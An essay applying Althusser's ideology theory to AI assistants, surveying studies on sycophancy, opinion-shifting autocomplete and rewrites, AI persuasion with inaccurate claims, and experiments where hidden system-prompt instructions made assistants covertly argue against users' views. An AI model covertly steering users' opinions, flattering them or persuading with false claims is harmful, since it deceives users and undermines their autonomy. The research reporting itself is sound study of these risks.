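Lamboloto (2025), in *Symptoms of Ideology?*, attributes reproduction to the school and sees ChatGPT as speeding it up. He writes about outcomes-based education in the Philippines, which defines in advance what graduates should be able to do and judges teaching by the results. A 2012 government policy linked university quality to "productivity and global competitiveness". A 2013 law added two years to basic education, with academic and vocational tracks. Students under pressure to produce measurable results find that ChatGPT produces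 them quickly, and Lamboloto thinks they come to value the result over the process of learning.

He calls his discussion of ChatGPT speculative and doesn't measure students' attitudes. The assistant could also hinder the school's teaching. A pupil who hands in a generated essay meets the school's requirement but skips most of the exercise, and may absorb less of both the skill and the submission that Althusser thought schools taught. To find out which effect is stronger, a monitor would have to observe how pupils use the assistant, because an audit of its answers wouldn't show this.

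Treating assistants as tools has a practical advantage because a school can set the topics of its pupils' conversations whether or not premises 3 and 4 hold. But this approach does not cover people who ask for advice at home, on an app that no institution chose for them.

For private use, the commercial explanation is more helpful. *Ask ChatGPT*, an article on digital capitalism, argues that companies develop generative AI for profit and that this shapes its other features. *Latent-surrealism* adds that companies offer free or limited versions to make people dependent before charging them. Products made for profit can still carry ideology, as newspapers do.

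The two explanations predict different answers. In Althusser's account, schools taught future workers and managers different lessons, so an assistant that worked like an ISA should vary its answers with the user's job. A company that wants to keep its customers has more reason to vary them with the user's existing opinions. A monitor could ask an assistant the same question about a pay dispute while posing first as a warehouse worker and a manager, then as a socialist and a conservative. Until someone finds that answers vary by job, it is better to assume that assistants are tools when an institution assigns them and ordinary products when people choose them.

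### Which earlier writers use Althusser

Several writers have applied Marxist theories of ideology to language models, but the word "ideology" in a title doesn't reliably show whether they use Althusser's concepts. Lamboloto uses them, although the ideological state apparatus in his paper is the school.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, an essay for the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, Villarreal (2023) adopts Althusser's concepts of ISAs and interpellation and argues that a language model can itself be addressed and given a role. His main example is the system prompt of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which set out its name and manner and, after some strange conversations, instructed it to refuse to discuss itself. This puts the model in the position of the pupil in Althusser's account of schooling. *Enabling self-identification in intelligent agent* (2024)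 similarly uses interpellation to model how an artificial agent might acquire an identity, but for engineering purposes.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek denies that a model could occupy that place. He quotes Paul Hoard's view that chatbots speak "from the position of established knowledge". Hoard's view resembles Althusser's point about schools' reputation for neutrality, and it is more directly relevant to public opinion than whether a model has a self.

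In *AI as Ideology*, Reid borrows only Althusser's definition of ideology as a representation of people's imaginary relationship to their real conditions of existence. He concludes that AI as a whole is ideology, whether or not a chatbot's answers are true. This conclusion is of little use for monitoring because it gives no reason to examine one assistant or school before another.

The best-known phrase in this literature is the title of literary scholar Leif Weatherby's Jacobin article, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (2023). The article begins with a boilerplate statement about community and inclusivity that a Vanderbilt University office sent out after a shooting at another university. The office apologised a day later because a footnote had credited ChatGPT with the first draft. Weatherby argues that such systems make ideology visible in quantitative form. A model learns which words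 tend to follow which, so its output can show what a culture usually says.

This echoes Althusser but doesn't use his concept of the apparatus. In an interview with Robin Manley about his book *Language Machines* (2025), Weatherby draws on Saussure, Marx and Lacan, and suggests that models heavily favour the present state of the language. His "ideology" is closer to a stock of commonplaces than to the outlook of a class. The idea has also spread well beyond Marxism. Sean Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer, reviewed the book in the agency's journal and took it as a warning about bias in intelligence analysis. The Vanderbilt case also fits the tool explanation rather well, since ChatGPT supplied the commonplaces but a university office decided to send them to its students.

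Other works are less closely related. Kronlund-Drouault relies on Marx and Gramsci, while Magee and colleagues rely on Lacan, whose psychoanalysis also influenced Althusser. In *AI and the false consciousness trap*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) warns that people who ascribe human traits to chatbots will consent "enthusiastically" to their own slavery. Lewis (2026) mentions Althusser only in passing in *Autoreflection*, a study of AI agents.

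### What Gramsci, Foucault, and Herman and Chomsky would look for

Gramsci used "hegemony" to mean leadership that a group wins by consent. The group gets others to accept its outlook as common sense and makes concessions to keep their support. A guide from Purdue University presents the ISAs as the main means by which hegemony works. The two theories overlap, but Gramsci paid more attention to bargaining and to the people who do the persuading, whom he called intellectuals. He included priests and managers among them.

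A monitor who followed Gramsci would ask who writes a company's guidelines, which outside experts it consults and what it changes after complaints. Althusser would see Grok as one more contradiction among the ISAs, whereas Gramsci would have reason to study it as an organised attempt to change what counts as common sense. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) applies Gramsci's and Chomsky's ideas about intellectuals to AI as a public voice. It warns that AI-generated accounts of atrocities may reproduce the inequalities of power that made the atrocities possible.

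Michel Foucault, who had studied under Althusser, described discipline as power that works by watching people, keeping records on them, comparing them with a norm and correcting them. Discipline requires neither a ruling class nor false beliefs. An assistant that never changed anyone's mind could still leave an employer with a record of which staff had asked about joining a union, and Althusser's theory gives a monitor little reason to look for that record.

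D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, borrows the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's image of a digital panopticon, a prison whose inmates willingly put themselves on view. The monitor would therefore ask who can read the conversation logs, how long the company keeps them, and whether schools or employers use them to judge people. It would also collect the advice assistants give about what is normal in grief, work or family life. According to an essay in The Ideas Letter, language models and psychiatry both shape what a person's experience means while appearing to offer neutral help. A survey of political opinions would miss this kind of influence.

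Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) implies that a monitor should examine AI companies' accounts. *The Propaganda Model Today* lists the book's five "filters" on the news as ownership, advertising, sources, flak (organised complaints) and anti-communism. According to LibreTexts' *The Propaganda Model*, these filters allow the powerful to fix the premises of public discussion. Four of them have fairly clear equivalents for assistants: investors, advertisers, the publishers whose pages an assistant can reach, and campaigns against unwelcome answers. The fifth, anti-communism, is dated, and critics have long found the model too deterministic.

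Its advantage over Althusser's theory is that it points to particular contracts and payments. It also allows for opposing pressures. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that companies need to earn trust to keep people paying for premium versions. If advertising does filter an assistant's answers, a free version with advertisements should give more favorable answers about the advertisers than the paid version does. A monitor can check this by asking both versions the same questions.

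## Being addressed as a subject by a chatbot

After devoting most of his essay to institutions, Althusser turns to how an institution's outlook becomes part of a particular person. His concept for this is interpellation, the kind of address that leads people to recognise themselves in a role. An assistant addresses people in every reply, so the concept may apply to assistants even if they are tools rather than ideological state apparatuses.

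### The hail in the street

Althusser's example is a police officer who shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street. One person turns round, realising that the officer means them, and for Althusser that turn makes the person a subject. The officer hasn't used force or argued for anything. Althusser remarks that such calls nearly always reach the person they are meant for, and that guilty consciences can't fully explain why.

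Althusser uses "subject" in both of its ordinary senses, a free agent who starts actions and answers for them, and someone under an authority, as in a king's subjects. He thinks people submit because they take themselves to be free. A girl who sees herself as a good student gets out her books without a teacher standing over her and experiences this as her own decision. Most people, he writes, "work all by themselves", and the police deal with the few "bad subjects" who don't.

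Althusser says he presents the street scene as a sequence only for convenience. In his account, people are subjects even before birth, since their parents already expect them and have a surname ready. In his longer example, from Christianity, a man called Peter is addressed by name on behalf of God, whom Althusser calls the Subject with a capital S. Peter is told who made him, what his place is and what he must do, and is promised that all will be well if he behaves accordingly.

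### How an assistant addresses its user

Users usually type in their own names, unlike Peter in Althusser's example, who didn't choose his. An assistant that stores details from past conversations can greet someone as a nurse with two children who is trying to get fit. She will probably accept this description because she supplied the details, but it leaves out other facts about her. An assistant that has stored her union membership may answer a question about strikes differently from one that has stored only that she has a mortgage.

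A chatbot addresses people differently from the Church. Slavoj Žižek takes up the political theorist Jodi Dean's suggestion that ideology now "interpellates subjects as individuals", calling them away from causes and towards living authentically and enjoying small pleasures. A personalised assistant fits Dean's version better than Althusser's, because it asks what the user wants and doesn't mention what God or the nation requires.

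The clearest match with Althusser is the role an assistant assigns its users. An operator can write a system prompt that treats everyone as a customer, a learner, a patient or a voter before they type anything. If a warehouse worker asks about back pain from lifting, an assistant set up for patients may suggest exercises, while one set up for employees may mention the right to safer equipment. Both answers could be correct, but they lead to different actions, and only the second involves the employer.

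Althusser also thinks ideology works through what seems too obvious to question. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which asks Grok for background on a post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, reproduced this feature for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about the pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the difference to one line in X's instructions to Grok, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, neither bias was statistically significant.

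X publishes those instructions, but someone who presses a button marked "explain" presumably expects plain background and doesn't look them up. The audit covered one topic and a small number of posts, and it didn't measure what readers believed afterwards.

It is harder to say who fills the role that God has in Althusser's religious example. Žižek argues that users imagine the chatbot as a master who knows, while the actual master is the company or person controlling the algorithm. If he is right, users themselves give the chatbot much of its authority.

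### Users who speak first, want praise or refuse

The user normally speaks first to an assistant and can tell it to be a strict tutor or a Marxist historian, whereas in Althusser's account ideology addresses the individual. Althusser has a partial answer to this objection, because he denies that the order of events matters. A pupil whose school has opened the account, written the system prompt and set the essay is already in the role of learner when she types her first question. The answer is much weaker for someone at home who asks a general assistant to argue against her, since she assigned both roles. Althusser would say that she was already a subject, but he says that of everyone. To distinguish her case from the pupil's, an investigator would do better to find out who assigned the roles.

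Another difficulty is that assistants tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested and traced it partly to post-training, because human raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A sycophantic assistant confirms the beliefs people already have, so it seems poorly suited to instilling new ones.

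Interpellation depends on recognition, and in Althusser's example the Church, like a flattering chatbot, tells Peter something he is glad to hear. Flattery can also strengthen a belief. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots left people more extreme and more certain in their views, and people regarded those chatbots as unbiased. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* raises the concern that sycophantic chatbots are replacing the people with whom users might question social norms.

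None of this supports the claim that the beliefs favour a ruling class. A flattering assistant will make a socialist more socialist and a conservative more conservative, so the more sycophantic assistants are, the more they should push people apart rather than in one direction.

Some users refuse the role. Althusser says little about people who refuse, except that the police deal with them, but the American philosopher Judith Butler discusses them further. In *The Psychic Life of Power* (1997), Butler asks why anyone turns round when hailed, and answers that people want recognition so much that they will accept it on bad terms. *Excitable Speech* (1997) imagines someone who turns only to protest that the name is wrong. The name may stick anyway, because other people keep using it. A census or a job application can also assign a name without anyone speaking it. But a name keeps its force only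 through repetition, and people can repeat it differently, as they did when they turned "queer" from an insult into a description they chose for themselves.

Butler's version of interpellation fits AI assistants better than Althusser's example of the police officer. Someone might tell a benefits agency's chatbot that she is a claimant with a legal right to a payment, not a customer. The chatbot may apologise and change its wording while the agency's system continues to process her as a customer. With a general assistant, she could change the role it gives her in one sentence. A role with little force is easy to refuse, so a useful test of how much force an institution's role has is whether someone can reject it and still get the service.

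### Kneeling first and believing afterwards

Althusser argues that belief follows from conduct, reversing the usual view that a man goes to Mass because he already believes in God. He cites a line he attributes, "more or less", to the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal: "Kneel down, move your lips in prayer, and you will believe." He argues that ideology exists in practices such as a Mass, a funeral, a sports club's match or a school day. He admits that he hasn't proved this and asks readers to be favourably disposed towards it.

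The strong form of the thesis almost reduces belief to conduct, and no opinion survey could test that. Pascal's line is a narrower claim, that conduct produces belief, and researchers can test it with a writing assistant. If it is right, people who write in favour of a position with an assistant's help should hold that position more strongly afterwards, and their views should change more than those of people who only read the same arguments.

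### Experiments with biased autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Two other groups used an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which offered to continue the text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society when helping one group, and that it was bad when helping the other.

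The assistant influenced what people wrote, as judged by 500 separate raters, and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in the article that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. GPT-3 tended to agree with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. An ordinary writing assistant without such instructions might have reinforced the writer's own opinion.

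Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and others then ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions favouring the tests, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help. The suggestions moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. The list had a weaker effect.

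This comparison is the best evidence for Pascal's line, because both groups met the arguments but only one wrote alongside them. However, the suggestions also appeared one at a time, when each was relevant, so people may simply have paid them more attention. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words and so never made the gesture Pascal describes. They may still have borrowed ideas in their own words, so their result doesn't cleanly separate reading from writing. A study could do that by showing some people the same suggestions appearing in an essay that somebody else is typing.

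The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions moved towards the bias, while the control group didn't move. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference, and Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped" in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This is close to what Althusser meant by obviousness, although people may also call a suggestion reasonable because it is reasonable.

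*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a partial explanation of how people can change their minds without feeling pressured. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had already chosen which ideas they saw. The paper compares this with how news organisations influence which issues the public considers important, and cautions that its evidence isn't strictly causal.

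The researchers in the autocomplete experiments also chose the topics, much as a teacher does when setting an essay.

### When the assistant rewrites the message

People also ask assistants to improve their own writing. Tsirtsis and colleagues in Oxford and Potsdam tested this with nine models, using posts or arguments on 13 contested topics. The Guardian reported the study in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026).

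The researchers told each model to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They then scored the original and the rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and took the difference. They counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side of the question, since few people would post the opposite of what they meant. The models still shifted the texts, mostly in similar directions. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, the shifts were towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism and away from atheism and the death penalty, a mix that doesn't clearly serve the interests of any one class.

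The models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but still tilted other people's posts against it. Auditors who only asked the models for their opinions would have got the direction of the tilt wrong.

To estimate the effect on a whole network, the study uses a model in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with what they see others post:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of others' posts after AI editing

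Here λ is stubbornness. In a simple version, everyone uses the AI, everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced. Each edit keeps a share m of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own neutral point. The final shift in average opinion is then the tilt of a single round of editing multiplied by:

(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9, so an average tilt of 2 points on a 100-point scale becomes a shift of nearly 4. The multiplier reached 8.9 under some settings in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, with 60% of users adopting the AI.

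The study measured the tilts in the texts, but it simulated the spread of opinion and had no data on anyone's actual beliefs. The simulation assumes that adopters post every edit and that readers don't discount polished posts. LinkedIn had offered its button for improving posts for more than two years, but dropped it shortly after the researchers submitted the paper.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people accept such edits. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the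 time. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

Readers who didn't know which version was AI-assisted judged the AI-assisted writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they wouldn't want this. A person who recognises their own opinion in a stronger one that a machine wrote is a good modern example of Althusser's "Yes, it really is me!" A less dramatic explanation is that writers accepted the exaggeration because the AI's paragraphs were clearer and more informative, as readers also judged.

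Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme, whereas the models in the Oxford and Potsdam study tended to push both sides of an issue the same way. This difference may arise because human readers rated long paragraphs in one study and software scored short posts in the other. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that, across more than 880,000 texts, AI polishing kept the core content while making styles more alike. But a post can keep its main point and still become firmer or milder, so this finding doesn't rule out a shift in the opinions expressed.

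Simple instructions don't seem to solve the problem. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position failed in Röttger and colleagues' study too. Choosing the least distorting of several drafts roughly halved the exaggeration, but writers then preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wants people to like its writing tool therefore has a reason to leave the exaggeration in. The exaggeration also affects readers, whose opinions moved 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale after AI-assisted paragraphs than after human ones. The extra effect came from the paragraphs the AI had distorted most.

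### Whether the new belief lasts

The autocomplete experiments recorded opinions soon after people finished writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues don't know whether the change in opinion lasts for weeks or whether repeated use adds to it, and the answers probably depend on which of their several proposed explanations is right. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, or infer their opinion from their own essay. In either case, the change might last as long as they remember the essay. But if the suggestions only made some arguments easier to recall for a while, the change should fade quickly.

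Repetition probably matters. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, although such judgements are different from convictions about property or the death penalty. Pascal's advice also concerned a habit, kneeling in church with others every week for years, whereas participants in the essay-writing experiments wrote one short essay for strangers. Researchers could run a fairer test by following classes that start using the same writing assistant in different terms, and asking the pupils for their opinions again some months after they stop.

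## How far assistants change opinions

In survey experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political question with an assistant instructed to persuade them. These conversations often move opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by ten or more. In everyday use, an assistant with the same instructions could try to persuade people only when the question came up. A field experiment published in November 2026 tested this situation and found that opinions hardly moved.

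### Conversations that researchers assign

The largest survey experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the models moved people 9.4 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

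Opinions about well-known politicians can be harder to shift. In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was still roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier American campaigns. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

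Part of these effects lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third remained in the American election experiment.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from either tailoring or conversation, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a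 200-word written message.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the available time.

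The claims that persuade people need not be true. In the 2025 study, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to fabricate facts did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the Science and Nature studies, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more claims eventually runs out of accurate ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, so a developer or operator can reduce this effect.

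The AI did not have to seem impartial to change people's opinions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. They still changed their minds, as the Peking University students did.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments guaranteed that the conversation took place. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to such a persuasive technology, its effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that AI's persuasive ability may be difficult to turn into real influence.

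Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, which ran on DeepSeek and Claude models and could search the web, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one through small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

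The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but ended with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

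Covert persuasion had a good chance of working on basic income, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, as a response to unemployment caused by their products. The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait for an opening and add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture".

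The topic came up less often than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic.

The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. The covert argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

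An average over the whole group understates the effect on people who met the topic. If nobody else changed their mind, then:

average change = share who met the topic × change among those who met it

Dividing the average change of 0.034 SD by the share of people exposed, 0.60, gives a change of about 0.057 SD per exposed person. Velez and colleagues make a stricter calculation, because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing the side it was supposed to. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, which gives a change of 0.068 SD for each person it reached.

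This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the topic's rarity explains only part of the difference. If hearing the argument in passing had worked as well as discussing it, reaching 51% of people would have produced an average change of about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. Most people who encountered the topic had read a remark about it while doing something else.

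Hearing more remarks did not seem to increase the effect. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would offer the most openings for the intended argument. The top third heard it in 1.87 conversations on average and the bottom third in 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the top third. Weekly surveys showed no build-up either. By contrast, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased material can produce increasingly large shifts, in experiments that included simulations of Twitter and a voice assistant. One or two remarks in eight weeks may be too few for repetition to matter.

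The comparison favours the open conversation in its timing, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would be about 0.13–0.15 SD after a month, still around four times the covert effect.

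The covert group also found the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would presumably lose more goodwill. However, the researchers changed only the system prompt, while a company could also train its model to persuade. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made some of them more wary.

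### When someone else sets the topic

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they chose the topic themselves, paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of the participants, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and steer web searches towards favourable sources. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.101 SD after three weeks, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

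| Test by Velez and colleagues | Who raised the topic | Change in opinion | Change measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert argument about basic income, eight weeks | The participant, if anyone | 0.034 SD | Not measured |
| Covert slant on social media, one assigned task | The researchers | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks, 0.03 SD after nine |
| Open argument about basic income, one conversation | The researchers | 0.36 SD | Not measured |

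The slant about social media was as well hidden as the argument about basic income, but its effect was about five times as large. Who chose the topic explains only part of the difference. The instruction about social media let the assistant make a full case, and opinions about social media may be easier to change. The researchers hadn't registered this test in advance. Still, it shows that a hidden slant can have a noticeable effect once people have a reason to discuss the subject.

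A school, employer or public agency can give people that reason, as a teacher does by setting an essay. If the essay were about basic income, nearly every pupil would encounter the subject that week, and most would read several paragraphs about it. The institution would then supply what covert persuasion lacked in the field experiment, possibly without intending to persuade anyone. None of these experiments tested this inference, because they all recruited adults who had agreed to take part in research.

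Assistants used in schools deserve serious attention because a lesson, much like a survey experiment, has a set topic, a set time and a reason to continue. Critics of survey experiments say that hardly anyone has long political discussions with a chatbot unless paid to, which is a fair objection for home use but a weaker one for lessons. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they averaged seven, so starting the conversation may be the main obstacle. A pupil who finds the school's assistant biased also can't easily switch to another, which removes the commercial penalty for manipulation.

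The effect in a classroom could also be much smaller. Some pupils will paste the answer into their essay without reading it. Others will hear the opposite view from the teacher or a friend an hour later. Most importantly, the assistants in these experiments were instructed to argue one side, and a school's assistant normally isn't. Assigning a topic only exposes pupils more to any slant the assistant already has.

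Companies can also set topics. The news story and home-page suggestions almost doubled the share of the covert group who came across the topic of basic income. At the earlier pace, it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people. An app that suggests questions does a little of what a teacher does, although its users can ignore the suggestions.

### Whether short experiments bear on Althusser

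A follower of Althusser could accept all these numbers and deny that they matter. Althusser was writing about how children, over years of school, come to find certain arrangements obvious, such as working for a wage in a business someone else owns. Eight weeks of remarks about basic income is very different from years of schooling. Velez and colleagues also chose the topic because opinions on it were still unsettled, while Althusser was interested in ideas so settled that people hardly think of them as opinions.

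The design of the experiments supports this defence. Like the comparison of the two Chinese Politics courses, they don't measure the effect of anything both groups received. If the ordinary assistant already presents wage labour as natural, the control group received that message too, and both groups also received it at school. The experiments could therefore find no effect from the hidden instruction even if the ordinary assistant had a large effect on opinion.

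Althusser also located ideology in what people do, but most of these experiments measured only what people think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information was the best method for changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, while most of the signatures it gained came from supporters.

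In a similar example from household spending, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, let some of about 4,000 Americans talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised them to cut back. This advice changed how their expectations of inflation affected their spending, but left their understanding of economics and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. A survey of beliefs would have missed most of this effect. Advice about money is also far more common in everyday use than political argument, and closer to the ordinary instruction that interested Althusser.

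But a theory explains nothing if no result could count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint about Marxism in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He thought Marx's original predictions were testable, but when they failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Anyone who says eight weeks is too short also needs to say how long would be enough and what they expect to find by then.

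The basic income experiment shows how easily results could be reinterpreted to fit Althusser's theory. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income 0.42 SD against it, but moved opponents only 0.22 SD in favour. A follower of Althusser could say that the ruling ideology supported the case against paying people who don't work. With the covert argument, however, opponents moved more than supporters (0.057 SD compared with 0.022 SD). The follower could then say that ideology works best in the open, or that the covert result is too small to count. Velez and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the covert result, that the assistant had more difficulty slipping in arguments against basic income and did so less often.

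The experiments count against one application of the theory, that an assistant can form consent on any subject just by being present in people's daily lives. If that were true, a hidden instruction should have had more effect on a subject where opinions were weakly held. It had very little effect, at least for a single policy over a few weeks.

One result of the social media test is closer to what Althusser had in mind. The slanted assistant made people less likely to say that scientists agree social media is harmful to mental health. Eight weeks later this belief was still about 0.1 SD weaker, whereas people's own view of whether social media does more good than harm had returned to where it started. This is only one of five items in an exploratory test, but if it holds up, an assistant may have a more lasting influence on what people think is generally accepted than on what they say they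 believe.

### A study that could count against the theory

A fair test would run for years in schools. It would assign whole schools at random, because pupils influence one another. Media sociologists have stressed this kind of influence since Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld's work in the 1950s. In *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, Badouard (2026) summarises this tradition's view that people mostly take their opinions from the groups they belong to, and that the media affect them indirectly, through what members of those groups pass on.

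All the schools would set the same essays on work, property and history for four years. In one group, pupils would research them with an ordinary assistant. In another, they would use the same assistant with a system prompt that made it mention serious alternatives whenever it described an arrangement as normal. If it explained how shareholders appoint a company's directors, for example, it would add that some firms belong to their employees. Pupils in a third group would use books and websites chosen by their teachers. Comparing the two groups with assistants would show whether the content of the answers matters. Comparing the ordinary assistant with the books would show whether the assistant adds anything to what school already does.

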